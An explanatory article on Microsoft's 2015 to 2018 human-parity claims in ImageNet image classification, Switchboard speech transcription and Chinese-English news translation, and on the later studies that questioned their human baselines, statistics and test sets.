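# Microsoft's Human-Parity Claims in Image Recognition, Speech Recognition and Translation, and Their Use in AI Forecasting

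## The 2015 ImageNet claim and the human score behind it

Between 2015 and 2018, researchers at Microsoft published three results in which a computer system matched or beat people at a task. The first, in February 2015, was for naming the objects in photographs from a collection called ImageNet. The others were for transcribing recorded telephone calls (October 2016) and translating Chinese news into English (March 2018). Other researchers have since disputed all three, but forecasters of AI progress still use them as milestones with specific dates.

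Each result comes from a benchmark, a fixed task and scoring rule that let researchers compare systems. Developers train a system on one set of examples and score it on another, the test set. The human baseline is the score people get when given the same task. A claim of human parity is a claim that the system's score equals or beats that baseline, or that the difference is not statistically significant.

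A human baseline always comes from particular people with a particular amount of practice, so a system can beat the reported human score without seeing as well as people do. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) describes benchmarks as "only proxies for real-world tasks". How good a proxy ImageNet was in 2015 depends a great deal on how its human score was obtained.

### The task and the result

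From 2010 a group of universities ran a yearly contest on a subset of ImageNet. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the contest in detail. Contestants got about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 categories, including "cowboy boot" and more than a hundred kinds of dog. The organisers withheld the labels of the 100,000 test photographs.

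Every photograph has exactly one official label, even if it shows a desk with a keyboard, a mouse and a coffee mug on it. So the contest allowed five guesses per image. The top-5 error is the share of images for which the official label is not among the five. The best single network in Microsoft's 2015 paper had a top-5 error of 5.71% on the validation images, a separate set for checking progress. When only its first guess counted, the error was 21.59%.

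*Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) reported a top-5 error of 4.94% on the ImageNet test set, using six networks combined. GoogLeNet, the Google network that won the 2014 contest, had an error of 6.66%, and the published human figure was 5.1%. The Microsoft networks had units that learned how strongly to pass on negative signals, which standard units block. A new rule for setting the starting weights made very deep networks trainable.

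Kaiming He and his colleagues claimed to be the first to surpass human-level performance "on this visual recognition challenge", but wrote that the result did not show machine vision to be better than human vision at recognising objects in general. They noted that machines still made obvious errors on everyday categories in cases that were trivial for people. Eckel's announcement for Microsoft, *Microsoft Researchers’ Algorithm Sets ImageNet Challenge Milestone*, opened with the stronger claim that the system had "eclipsed the abilities of people" to classify the contest's objects, though it repeated the caveat further down. In it Jian Sun, one of the four researchers, said that computers sometimes have trouble telling a sheep from a cow, which people do easily, but are better than people at telling one breed of sheep from another.

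### Where the 5.1% came from

The human score comes from one person, Andrej Karpathy, who was then at the Stanford lab that organised the contest. Karpathy (2014), in *What I learned from competing against a ConvNet on ImageNet*, recounts that he first thought of hiring online workers, then of paying undergraduates, and then organised a labelling party among his colleagues, but the task was too hard for any of these plans to work. Even after he used GoogLeNet's predictions to cut the list from 1,000 categories to about 100, people kept missing categories and made errors on 13% to 15% of images, so he eventually labelled the images himself.

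He practised on 500 validation images and then labelled 1,500 test images, at about one a minute. His screen showed the photograph next to the list of categories, each with 13 example pictures. In September 2014, his top-5 error on the test images was lower than GoogLeNet's (5.1% against 6.8%), a difference that Russakovsky and colleagues found statistically significant (one-sided p = 0.022).

A second annotator practised on only 100 images, then labelled 258 with an error rate of about 12%. Nearly half of the mistakes came from not noticing that the right category was on the list. If the organisers had published the 12% figure as the human baseline, GoogLeNet would already have been "superhuman" in 2014, by a wide margin.

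Russakovsky and colleagues also calculated an "optimistic" human error on the 204 images that both annotators had labelled, counting an image as correct if either person had got it right. This gave 2.4%, against 4.9% for GoogLeNet. The human figure is somewhat doubtful because it represents only five images, two of which the researchers thought had wrong official labels, and because the method allowed the humans up to ten guesses per image where the machine had five. It does show that the two people tended to fail on different images, so a team would probably beat either of them alone. This is relevant to the 2015 claim because He and colleagues compared six combined networks with one person.

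The types of mistake are more informative than the totals. Karpathy got about 76 images wrong. In 28 of these he confused similar kinds of animal, mostly dogs, monkeys, snakes and birds, and in another 18 he had not realised that the category existed. These two groups make up about 60% of his errors, and they stem more from limited knowledge of zoology and the difficulty of remembering a long list than from poor eyesight. GoogLeNet confused similar kinds only 7 times. It failed on 22 images with a very small or thin object, such as an ant on a flower stem, on 13 with colour filters, and on 6 that showed the object in a form such as a drawing, toy or statue. Karpathy made no errors on small objects or on drawings and toys.

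By mid-February 2015, several groups had passed Karpathy's score, and he added a note to his post: "Human accuracy is not a point. It lives on a tradeoff curve." People can lower their error rate with more effort and expertise. His labmates, who had little training or patience, had error rates of up to 15%. Karpathy reached 5.1% after a week of the exercise, which he stopped enjoying after some 200 images. He guessed that a group of very dedicated experts might reach 3%, with about 2% as an optimistic lower limit. He extrapolated both figures from which of his own mistakes looked fixable, and nobody had measured them. His general point seems right, and it means that Microsoft's system passed one point on the curve, roughly a diligent person's error rate after a week of practice.

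### How much a gap of 0.16 points can show

Even on that one test, the gap between the human and machine scores is too small to show which was more accurate. Karpathy labelled 1,500 images, and a different 1,500 would have given a somewhat different score. A confidence interval is the range of true error rates compatible with the measured one, given the number of images tested. For a measured error rate p on n images, the usual 95% interval is p plus or minus 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). With p = 0.051 and n = 1,500, the square root is about 0.0057, so the interval is about 4.0% to 6.2%.

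The machine's 4.94% error rate is well within the margin of error around Karpathy's score. The machine's score is precise to within about 0.13 points because it comes from 100,000 images, so most of the uncertainty in the comparison comes from the human score. To measure his error rate to within 0.16 points, the gap between the two scores, Karpathy would have had to label roughly 73,000 images, which would have taken about 1,200 hours at his pace.

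This interval also covers only the chance variation in which images were sampled. It leaves out the choice of person, which mattered more because the two annotators differed by about 7 percentage points. The 2015 evidence therefore suggests that the system had matched one well-practised labeller under the contest's rules. That was a big change from a few years earlier, and Karpathy wrote that the speed of progress astonished him.

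### New photographs and better-prepared people

A trained system has an advantage over people when the test set comes from the same source as the training set. A network trained on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs has adapted to their typical framing and lighting and to the kinds of things people posted on Flickr, while people learn to recognize dogs and teapots in many different settings. Distribution shift is the term for a difference between a system's training data and the data on which it is tested or used.

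Benjamin Recht and three colleagues looked for this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). They followed ImageNet's original collection process as closely as they could to build a new test set, ImageNetV2, with the same categories. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. The drop has at least two possible explanations. The networks may have been fitted too closely to the old photographs, or the new ones may have been harder or had worse labels.

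To find out, Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) tested people on both sets in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, a project that took over a year. They first replaced the scoring rule. Counting only the first guess marks a system wrong for naming the desk when the official label is the mouse. Allowing five guesses is too generous, since ImageNet has five kinds of turtle and a system can name all five for any picture of a turtle. Three of the researchers therefore reviewed every distinct prediction that 72 networks had made on about 40,000 images and marked each as right or wrong. Under the resulting measure, multi-label accuracy, a system gets one guess, and any correct label counts.

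Five of the researchers then trained for two months. They practised identifying terriers and stingrays, wrote a labelling guide and could consult 100 example pictures per category, compared with Karpathy's 13. Each then labelled 2,000 images, half from the original validation set and half from ImageNetV2, without knowing which set each image came from. The table shows multi-label accuracy in percent for the five people, for the best network of 2020, and for ResNet-50, a standard network that He and colleagues published later in 2015. "Objects" means the 590 categories that are not living things.

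| | All, original | All, new | Objects, original | Objects, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 84.2 | 75.7 | 82.5 | 72.8 |
| Best network of 2020 | 95.5 | 89.6 | 95.0 | 89.1 |
| Person A | 91.9 | 91.1 | 97.0 | 96.7 |
| Person B | 94.7 | 93.9 | 98.3 | 97.8 |
| Person C | 96.2 | 96.7 | 99.1 | 99.8 |
| Person D | 95.7 | 94.8 | 98.8 | 98.4 |
| Person E | 97.3 | 96.5 | 98.8 | 97.0 |

On the original photographs, only the newest networks came near the best person, who was still slightly ahead in a paired test (p = 0.037). Shankar and colleagues also estimated that their five labellers were 3 to 9 points better than the networks of early 2015. If that is right, the claim of superhuman accuracy was about five years early for comparisons with well-trained people.

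On objects, the best person led the best network by 4.1 points on the old photographs and by 10.7 on the new ones. All five people beat that network on objects in both sets. Of the ten images that every person got wrong, nine showed dogs and one showed a monkey. Of the 27 images that all 72 networks got wrong, 19 showed objects, including a cup, a nail and a spotlight. "Spotlight" was also one of the Microsoft system's worst categories in 2015.

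Each person's accuracy on the new photographs was within a point of their accuracy on the old ones, so the new photographs were no harder for people. The networks, including one trained on a billion Instagram pictures, lost 5 to 8 points. Recht and colleagues had found a drop of 11 to 14 points. The smaller drop suggests that the labels and the scoring rule caused part of the original one, but a real weakness remained after correcting for them.

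The human scores should be discounted slightly because the five participants were the study's own authors, and three of them had reviewed the test images earlier, though they stayed away from the data for six months before training. The two newcomers, D and E, also beat the best network on both sets, so memory is unlikely to explain the result. A more serious limit is that the participants had spent weeks studying dog breeds and had consulted a dog-show judge. This put them far along Karpathy's curve, so the study provides little evidence of how an untrained person would do.

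### The machines pull ahead

Two years later, networks had overtaken people overall. In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) reviewed all 676 apparent mistakes that a large Google network made on the 20,000 images with multi-label answers. A panel of five debated the hard cases. In one case, the network had labelled a picture of dough "bagel", and the dough was an unbaked bagel. The panel concluded that about 44% of the apparent mistakes were correct, unclear, or the fault of a bad label. It judged around 40% of the remaining mistakes to be "major", meaning that a person who knew the categories would find them obviously wrong.

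They then rescored the best person from the 2020 study, person E, on the corrected labels. Person E scored 97.4% on the 1,000 original images, and the best network scored 98.6%. The network's advantage came from images of living things, where it scored 98.4% and person E scored 95.4%. Person E scored slightly higher on objects, 99.0% to 98.8%.

That last difference is too small to show that people still lead on objects. The sample contained about 590 object images, so 0.2 points is roughly one photograph. The overall lead of 1.2 points is about twelve photographs. The corrections may also have helped the networks a little, since the panel looked for missing labels only where a network appeared to be wrong. The gap of about ten points on objects came from the new photographs, but the 2022 comparison with person E used only the old ones, so it does not show whether networks had closed that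 gap by then.

### Wrong labels, and what the score still measures

As accuracy rises, errors in the answer key make up a larger share of the remaining errors. Russakovsky and colleagues had found wrong labels on only about 5 of 1,500 images, but they were inspecting the images that Karpathy or GoogLeNet had missed. Later estimates are far higher. For *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026), Volkov, Kisel and colleagues asked trained annotators to recheck all 50,000 validation images, and found about 12% of the original labels to be wrong, including those on the 3.8% of images that contain nothing from any of the 1,000 categories. A third of the images show objects from more than one category. Shankar and colleagues had put that share at 18%. The difference comes largely from how hard the annotators looked, so the answer key also depends on the effort put into it.

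This slightly complicates the 2015 comparison. If about one label in eight was also wrong in the test set, even a person with perfect knowledge would often have disagreed with the answer key, though with five guesses some of those answers would still have been marked correct. Karpathy had practised on images with the same sort of labels, so he was probably learning ImageNet's labelling conventions in part. The networks had far more opportunity to learn them, from 1.2 million examples.

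The same effect is clearer in the models of 2026. Volkov and colleagues found that EVA-02, a network trained on ImageNet's own labels, scored 91.3% on the old answer key and 91.4% on the new one, counting only the first guess. GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model from OpenAI that can also discuss a picture or read the text in it, went from 72.5% to 77.6%. EVA-02 is better at sorting photographs into ImageNet's 1,000 categories, but that does not make it the more capable system overall.

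The ranking also depends on what surrounds the object. On whole images, EVA-02 led the general-purpose model Gemma 4 by 16 points, but when Volkov and colleagues cut each object out of its surroundings, EVA-02 fell to 58.0%, slightly below Gemma 4 at 59.7%. Many of the cut-outs are small, which makes this a hard test. Toys and drawings, which were a source of errors for GoogLeNet in 2014, still lowered every model's accuracy, by up to 10 points for networks trained on ImageNet labels and by about 2 points or less for the general-purpose models.

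Very little of the original difficulty remains. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) collected the 1,892 validation images that 66 classifiers all get wrong and checked them against the new annotations. About 61% had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% of all images. Only 204 of the 50,000 validation images showed a single, correctly labelled object that none of the classifiers could name. According to Volkov and colleagues, researchers still report first-guess accuracy on the 2012 labels more than any other figure in visual recognition. Among the highest-scoring models, a further half-point may well reflect closer agreement with wrong labels.

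Correcting the answer key no longer produces a purely human standard either. For *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026), Kisel, Volkov and colleagues relabelled 625 of the categories, then revisited difficult images where the answers of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, disagreed with those of their trained annotators. In about half of these cases, the annotators accepted the model's answer or added it to their own. For the full relabelling, Volkov and colleagues now routinely show annotators such predictions, and acknowledge that this may shift the labels towards the models' answers.

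## The 2016 Switchboard claim and the accuracy of human transcribers

In October 2016 Microsoft made its second claim, which was about transcribing telephone calls. Such calls had been one of the hardest tests for speech recognisers since the 1990s, because people on the phone hesitate, restart sentences and run words together.

Researchers score a transcript by lining it up with a careful reference transcript and counting the differences. The word error rate is

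WER = (S + D + I) / N

where S, D and I are the numbers of words substituted, deleted and inserted, and N is the number of words in the reference. If a caller says "I was going to call you" and the transcript has "I is going call you up", there is one error of each kind in six words, a word error rate of 50%. On a collection of calls named Switchboard, a good recogniser had an error rate of 43% in 1995, according to *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (2015). Cambridge University got to 19.3% in 2000, and IBM to 8.0% in 2015.

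Microsoft used a test from 2000 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It has two halves, each with 40 speakers and a little over 21,000 words. In the Switchboard half, strangers discuss an assigned topic. In the CallHome half, friends and relatives talk about whatever they like.

### The claim and its human score

*Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016) initially reported error rates of 5.9% on Switchboard and 11.1% on CallHome for its system, compared with 5.9% and 11.3% for professional transcribers. The system made about a dozen fewer errors than the transcribers on Switchboard, too few to show after rounding. In the revised version, the system's error rates were 5.8% and 11.0%.

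A gap of 0.1 points on 21,400 words is about 21 words. If each word were an independent trial, a 5.9% error rate on a test of this size would have a 95% confidence interval of about 0.3 points either way. The real interval is wider because errors cluster by speaker. Two of the Microsoft researchers later confirmed that the difference was not statistically significant.

Microsoft got the human score from a commercial vendor that already transcribed audio for it every week. It added the NIST recordings to one week's batch without comment. One transcriber typed each recording from scratch, and a second listened again and corrected the text. Both heard the same short segments as the machine, from one side of the call at a time. This kept the two voices apart but removed the rest of the conversation, which might have helped the transcribers make out unclear words.

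The human baseline was therefore the routine quality of transcription that a large customer receives. The 2017 journal version by Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, *Toward Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, is more careful about this. It drops "Achieving" from the title, describes the baseline as "commercial bulk transcription", and says the conclusion applies only "given sufficient matched training data".

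The transcribers and the machine also made different kinds of errors, which the total error rates don't show. On CallHome, the transcribers left out 6.5% of the words and the machine 3.3%, but the machine substituted wrong words more often (6.5%, against 4.1% for the transcribers). The transcribers' most common single error was omitting the word "I". Xiong and colleagues suggested that people avoid writing down what they are unsure of, or that professional transcribers have to work fast. More time and clearer instructions might well reduce these omissions, which made up much of the human error rate.

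### IBM's three transcribers

IBM's speech group thought 5.9% looked high because researchers had long quoted a human error rate of 4%. That figure, however, rested on a "personal communication" with no published data. In March 2017, *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*, by Saon, Kurata and colleagues, reported a new measurement on the same test. The transcription company Appen picked three transcribers for the quality of their past work and taught them the conventions of the reference transcripts. Each spent 12 to 14 hours on each hour of audio, and a fourth, senior transcriber then checked the results.

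| Word error rate, % | Switchboard | CallHome |
|---|---|---|
| Transcriber 1, before / after checking | 6.1 / 5.6 | 8.7 / 7.8 |
| Transcriber 2, before / after checking | 5.3 / 5.1 | 6.9 / 6.8 |
| Transcriber 3, before / after checking | 5.7 / 5.2 | 8.0 / 7.6 |
| Microsoft's vendor | 5.9 | 11.3 |
| Microsoft's system, revised figures | 5.8 | 11.0 |
| IBM's system, March 2017 | 5.5 | 10.3 |

On Switchboard, whether the machine beat humans depends on the transcriber. IBM's system narrowly beat transcriber 1 even after the senior transcriber had checked the transcript, but it lost to the checked transcripts of the other two. On CallHome, all three transcribers beat the best machine, and even the worst unchecked transcript had an error rate 1.6 points lower. Saon and colleagues concluded that parity was within reach on Switchboard and "a distant dream" on CallHome.

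IBM's measurement is also biased, slightly in favor of the human transcribers. Its headline human error rates, 5.1% on Switchboard and 6.8% on CallHome, are those of transcriber 2, whom the researchers chose for having the lowest error rate on the test itself. The three checked transcripts average 5.3% and 7.4%, a difference too small to change the CallHome result.

The bigger difference is that IBM's transcribers could listen to the whole conversation, as two members of the Microsoft team, Stolcke and Droppo (2017), note in their reply, *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription*. That probably helped most on CallHome, where callers share a history and use names and expressions that a stranger has to work out. IBM's best transcriber dropped the word "I" 20 times there, while Microsoft's vendor dropped it 73 times. Microsoft's method is fairer for comparing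 a person and a machine on identical input, but IBM's is better for judging whether a machine can replace a careful transcriber. By IBM's standard, the machines of early 2017 were well behind on CallHome.

### Had the machines heard these speakers before?

Thirty-six of the 40 Switchboard test speakers also appear in the standard training recordings, some of them in as many as eight conversations. Saon and colleagues argued that recognisers memorise the speech patterns of people they were trained on, which would inflate Switchboard scores. They preferred their system's average error rate over six test sets, about 8%.

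One of those sets, from 2003, allows a rough comparison between IBM's system and human transcribers. The system had an error rate of about 8%. In an earlier study that used data from the same set, very careful transcribers disagreed with one another on 4.1% to 4.5% of words, and hurried ones on 9.6%.

Stolcke and Droppo replied by comparing the four Switchboard speakers who were not in the training data with the other 36. Microsoft's system had a higher average error rate on the four, 7.5% against 5.9%, but so did the human transcribers, at 7.7% against 6.0%. Since the transcribers had not been trained on any of the speakers' voices, the four were evidently harder to understand. This is good evidence that overlap does not explain most of the result, though four speakers are too few to rule out a small advantage from it. The comparison also does not address the CallHome gap. Only 15 of the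 nearly 2,000 hours in IBM's training data were CallHome calls, so CallHome was a distribution shift for the machine.

### The kinds of mistake

Stolcke and Droppo also found that the machine and the vendor's transcribers tended to make more errors on the same speakers and to get the same short words wrong. At a conference in 2017 they showed visitors pairs of faulty transcripts, one human and one automatic, next to the reference. The visitors picked out the human one in 188 of 353 trials, or 53%, which is not significantly better than guessing (p ≈ 0.12). A technical fault prevented audio playback, so the result applies only to judgments made from the text.

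One clear exception was that the system often wrote "uh-huh" where the speaker had said "uh". It did this 29 times on Switchboard and 45 times on CallHome, while the transcribers did so 4 and 5 times. "Uh" means that the speaker wants to go on talking, and "uh-huh" tells the other person to go on, so people rarely mix them up. Hurried transcribers had labelled much of the training data and had treated these sounds inconsistently, which may partly explain the system's errors. The confusion added only about 0.2 points to the error rate.

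Errors that make up a small share of the score can still matter a great deal in use. *Assessing the Reliability, Accuracy, and Relevance of Artificial Intelligence Speech Recognition*, a 2026 review of recognisers in medicine, cites tests in which Google's and Amazon's systems got "mm-hm" and "uh-uh" wrong in over 90% of cases. Patients can use these sounds to answer yes or no during a consultation.

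### From 5.1% to 2.3%

In August 2017 Microsoft reported a 5.1% word error rate on Switchboard, the same as IBM's best transcriber. In *The Microsoft 2017 Conversational Speech Recognition System*, Xiong, Wu and colleagues (2017) described adding more networks and a language model that used earlier parts of the conversation, a kind of context that IBM's transcribers had but Microsoft's lacked. They gave no CallHome figure. They also accepted that human accuracy is a range that depends on effort, much as Karpathy had concluded about ImageNet.

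*Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark* (Faria, Janin and colleagues, 2022) reports results using reference transcripts that a professional linguist had corrected. Most of the corrections restored contractions. A script had split every contraction into two words, such as "I'm" into "I am", so one mishearing could count as two errors. The researchers also stopped penalising systems for leaving out sounds such as "uh-huh". Under the new scoring, the error rate of an IBM research system fell from the published 4.3% to 2.3%, while the two best human transcription services had error rates of 4.3% and 4.8%.

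This is much stronger evidence than the 2016 result. The two-point gap amounts to more than 400 words, and the linguist had consulted the human transcripts but none of the automatic ones, which should have favoured the human transcribers, if either side. However, IBM's developers had acknowledged that they tuned their system on this test set and that most of its speakers were in the training data. The human transcripts also came, again, from commercial services working on ordinary terms, and nobody repeated IBM's more laborious procedure on the corrected references.

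Faria and colleagues also tested commercial speech recognition products. Microsoft's had an error rate of 4.5% on uncut recordings, between the rates of the two human services. It cost about 3 cents a minute, while the human services charged $1.25 and $2.75. Within six years, the 2016 claim had become true of an ordinary product for this kind of call.

### Other speakers

Accuracy on Switchboard is weak evidence of accuracy for people who talk differently from its callers. Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020), in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, ran recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans, matching the recordings by age, gender and length. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Microsoft's recogniser had the lowest error rates, at 27% and 15%. More than half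 the words were wrong in the transcripts of 23% of the Black speakers' clips, compared with 1.6% of the white speakers'.

Vocabulary and grammar do not seem to explain the gap. The systems' vocabularies covered 98% to 99% of the words that either group used, and the gap was just as large when Black and white speakers said identical phrases. Koenecke and colleagues concluded that the problem was how the systems turn sound into words, and recommended training on more varied speech. They did not measure human error, since expert transcripts served as the reference, so the study cannot show how far these systems were from parity. But even for white speakers, Microsoft's product had about three times the error rate of its research system on Switchboard.

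### Noise, echo and several people at once

OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper, released in 2022, was trained on a far larger and more varied collection of speech. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022) compared Whisper with professional transcription services on 25 recordings that included broadcasts, phone calls and meetings. The purely human services were more accurate than Whisper by a fraction of a percentage point.

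In some conditions, speech recognisers are now clearly ahead of ordinary listeners. De Oliveira, Peer and Gerkmann (2026), in *Too Good to Be True*, had 20 people transcribe short English recordings, which they could replay as often as they liked. The listeners got 95.1% of words right on clean speech and 85.6% in noise, while a recent version of Whisper got 98.1% and 94.1%. The listeners were volunteers rather than professionals, but Whisper's 8.5-point lead in noise is large.

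Averages like these leave out how badly a recogniser can fail. Whisper sometimes repeats a phrase over and over, and in the worst case it produced more than 20 errors for every word spoken. De Oliveira and colleagues capped each recording's error rate at 100% to keep such cases from dominating the average. According to a University of Zurich summary of a separate experiment by Patman and Chodroff, people who could not make out a sentence tended to write down fragments of it, while Whisper was more likely to fill the gaps with fluent but completely wrong text. A reader would find the fluent errors harder to spot.

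Results also vary with the language, the room and the length of the speech. Hoffner, Weihe and colleagues (2025), in *Hearing deficits of transformer-based ASR for anechoic and spatial signals*, gave Whisper a test that audiologists use to diagnose hearing loss. On unpredictable American English sentences in noise, the largest model performed like a person with mild hearing loss. To recognize half the words of German speech in rooms that echo, it needed the speech to be at least 5.9 decibels stronger relative to the noise than human listeners did, or about four times as powerful. *Accented sentence and word recognition*, a comparison of Whisper with 75 people, found more errors on Spanish-accented than on American-accented English. People did better than the models on single words cut out of their sentences.

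Meetings are harder still, because people interrupt each other. According to *Enabling automatic transcription of child-centered audio recordings from real-world environments* (2025), a recogniser often transcribed only the louder of two simultaneous speakers, where human annotators typically got both. *Building a Production Greek-English Speech Recognizer* (2026) reports that when people in real English meetings talked over each other, one commercial system had a word error rate of 53% and recovered only about 18% of the words of whichever speaker it treated as second. Adding another model brought the error rate down to 38%. The developers left that fix out of their product, partly because overlapping speech made up only 3.2% of the audio, so the fix would have cut the error rate for a whole meeting by less than one percentage point.

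## The 2018 translation claim and the tests that disputed it

Microsoft's third claim, in March 2018, was about translating Chinese news into English. Researchers can check an image label or a transcript against an answer key, but a sentence usually has many good translations, and two of them may share few words. Software can score a translation by how much its wording overlaps with a human reference translation, but a perfect translation in different words gets a low score. Overlap is therefore a poor way to compare two very good translations, so someone who reads both languages has to judge which is better.

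### What Microsoft meant by parity

*Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue and colleagues, 2018) defines human parity in two ways. Under the intuitive definition, a machine reaches parity if a bilingual person judges its translation to be equivalent in quality to a human one. The statistical definition, which Hassan and colleagues tested, requires only "no statistically significant difference" between the scores people give to machine and human translations of a test set. They noted that meeting this definition would not make the system better than people or free of errors, and that the result might not hold for other languages or kinds of text.

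Microsoft tested its systems on 2,001 news sentences from the 2017 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which runs an annual contest between translation systems. Its best system combined the output of nine neural networks and translated each sentence without the rest of the article as context. Microsoft bought new human translations from a vendor because the contest's own were known to contain errors. Bilingual crowd workers saw one Chinese sentence and one English version at a time, and used a slider to rate, from 0 to 100, how accurately the English conveyed the meaning. The system averaged 69.0 and the new human translations 68.5.

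The contest's original human translations averaged only 62.1 in the same test, and the 2017 winner, a system from the Chinese company Sogou, averaged 62.3. The trade publication Slator pointed out that Microsoft had therefore also inadvertently shown that Sogou's system had reached parity with those translators. As with speech, whether a system reaches parity depends on which people supply the human baseline.

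A more basic weakness of the statistical definition is that failing to find a difference does not show that two things are equal. The fewer sentences people score, the harder it is for any difference to reach significance, so almost any system would reach parity in a small enough test. To show equality, researchers would have to set in advance a range of differences too small to matter, then show that the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within it. Microsoft set no such range. It reported at least 1,827 ratings per system, but many were repeat ratings of the same sentences. In *Statistical Power and Translationese in Machine Translation Evaluation*, Graham, Haddow and Koehn (2020) counted only 181 different sentences in the released data.

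### Whole articles instead of single sentences

Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, suspected that people miss some translation errors by a machine when they see sentences in isolation. They hired professional translators with an average of almost 14 years' experience to choose between Microsoft's machine and human translations without knowing which was which. Four judged adequacy, meaning how well each version conveyed the Chinese. Another four saw only the English and judged its fluency.

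Each translator got 55 whole articles and 120 single sentences in random order, all from news originally written in Chinese. In five of the articles and 16 of the sentences, the researchers had scrambled the words of one version to catch careless raters. The table leaves these items out.

| Share of judgments, % | Machine better | Tie | Human better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy, single sentences | 50 | 9 | 41 |
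| Adequacy, whole articles | 37 | 11 | 52 |
| Fluency, single sentences | 32 | 17 | 51 |
| Fluency, whole articles | 22 | 29 | 50 |

Raters clearly preferred the human translation for fluency, whether they judged sentences or articles. On adequacy, the machine was slightly ahead for sentences and well behind for articles. Läubli and colleagues checked these splits with a sign test, which calculates how likely a split at least that uneven would be if every judgment were a coin toss. The test excludes ties. Of the n remaining judgments, the human translation would win n/2 on average, with a standard deviation of √n/2. For sentences it won 86 of 189, which is 8.5 below the expected 94.5, with a standard deviation of 6.9. A gap of at least that size would occur by chance about a quarter of the time (p = 0.244). For articles it won 104 of 178, which is 15 above the expected 89, with a standard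 deviation of 6.7 (p ≈ 0.03).

The second figure is weaker than it looks, because the sign test assumes independent judgments and all four adequacy raters judged the same 50 articles. The raters also disagreed often. Two raters gave the same verdict on an article 49% of the time, for a kappa of 0.13 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). By majority verdict, the human version won 25 articles, the machine won 16 and 9 were ties, which is not a significant difference (p ≈ 0.2). For fluency, the human version won 33 to 12, which is significant. The experiment therefore gives solid evidence that the human articles read better, but only suggestive evidence that they were more accurate.

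The shift between sentences and articles is still informative, because the two raters behind the sentence figures for adequacy chose the machine's version for 50% of sentences but only 36% of articles. The sentence figures exclude the other two raters, who had already seen some of the sentences in their articles.

In one six-sentence article about a new app, the human translator called the app "WeChat Move the Car" throughout, while the machine called it "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move". Someone who sees only one of the sentences has little reason to object to the name in it, but a reader of the whole article would think it was about three different apps.

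Läubli and colleagues described their work as "not a direct replication", because they had also used professionals instead of crowd workers and asked them to choose between translations rather than score them. They added that a different result did not mean either team had made an error.

### Chinese that began as English

About half of the Chinese text in Microsoft's test had been translated from English. The WMT organisers had translated 1,000 sentences of English news into Chinese so that they could use one test set for both directions, and Microsoft's system and its human translators then translated them back into English. Translated text tends to be simpler and more conventional than text originally written in the language, traits that researchers call translationese. *Attaining the Unattainable?* (Toral, Castilho and colleagues, 2018) found that the original Chinese had a 13% higher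 ratio of distinct words to total words than the translated Chinese.

Five people ranked three English versions of 503 sentences: Microsoft's machine translation, Microsoft's human translation and Google Translate's. The raters went through each article in order and could see the neighbouring Chinese sentences. A rating algorithm turned the rankings into scores. On sentences originally written in Chinese, the human translation scored 1.94 and Microsoft's system 1.20, a significant difference. On those originally in English, the system scored 1.06 and the human translation 0.77, but the difference was not significant. Google Translate scored far lower on both.

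Professional translators also favored the human translations more strongly than the other raters did. On texts originally written in Chinese, the human lead was 1.05 among the two professionals and 0.38 among the three others, who were language-technology researchers and native speakers of Chinese. The professionals agreed with each other more often, too. With only five raters, these differences could partly reflect individual taste, but they fit the idea that non-professionals overlook subtler errors.

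The strongest evidence comes from Microsoft's own ratings, because a change of method can't explain the result. When Toral and colleagues reanalysed them, the human translations led by about 5 points out of 100 on sentences originally written in Chinese and had no lead on those originally written in English. Graham and colleagues split the scores from Microsoft's main comparison in the same way and found that the reported tie came from averaging two opposite gaps. The human translations led by 67.1 to 64.3 on Chinese originals, while the machine led by 73.8 to 70.0 on English originals.

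Simpler text may not be the only reason for this. Toral and colleagues found that much of the translated Chinese that Microsoft's human translators had to work from was ungrammatical or awkward. One sentence had been translated into Chinese from English that began "A front-row seat to the stunning architecture". The human translators turned it back into English as "Take a look of the astounding architecture", and the machine produced "A sneak peek at the stunning architecture".

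The problem went well beyond Microsoft's test. Zhang and Toral (2019), in *The Effect of Translationese in Machine Translation Test Sets*, found that translated source text inflated the scores people gave machine translations and sometimes changed the ranking of systems. *Translationese in Machine Translation Evaluation* (2019), an earlier version of the paper by Graham and colleagues, covers 16 translation directions in the 2017 and 2018 contests. In all 16, average scores were higher on translated source text, by 1.7 to 18 points. The organisers stopped using translated source text in 2019.

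### How many sentences a fair test needs

Only 92 of the 181 sentences in Microsoft's main comparison were originally written in Chinese. A test's statistical power is its probability of detecting a real difference, and researchers usually aim for at least 80%. In Microsoft's ratings of those 92 sentences, the machine translation scored higher than the human one about 44% of the time. Graham and colleagues calculated that for a gap of this size, a test has a power of 19% with 55 items and 34% with 110, and needs about 385 to exceed 80%. A test with 92 sentences would therefore miss the gap more than half the time.

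They then repeated the evaluation with a large enough sample. Crowd workers again scored translations from 0 to 100, covering about 900 different sentences per version, all originally written in Chinese and shown in their original order. The human translations averaged 80.3 and Microsoft's system 76.5, a significant difference. This is the best single test of the 2018 claim. It kept the crowd workers and the scoring scale, so the human lead does not depend on professional raters or pairwise choices.

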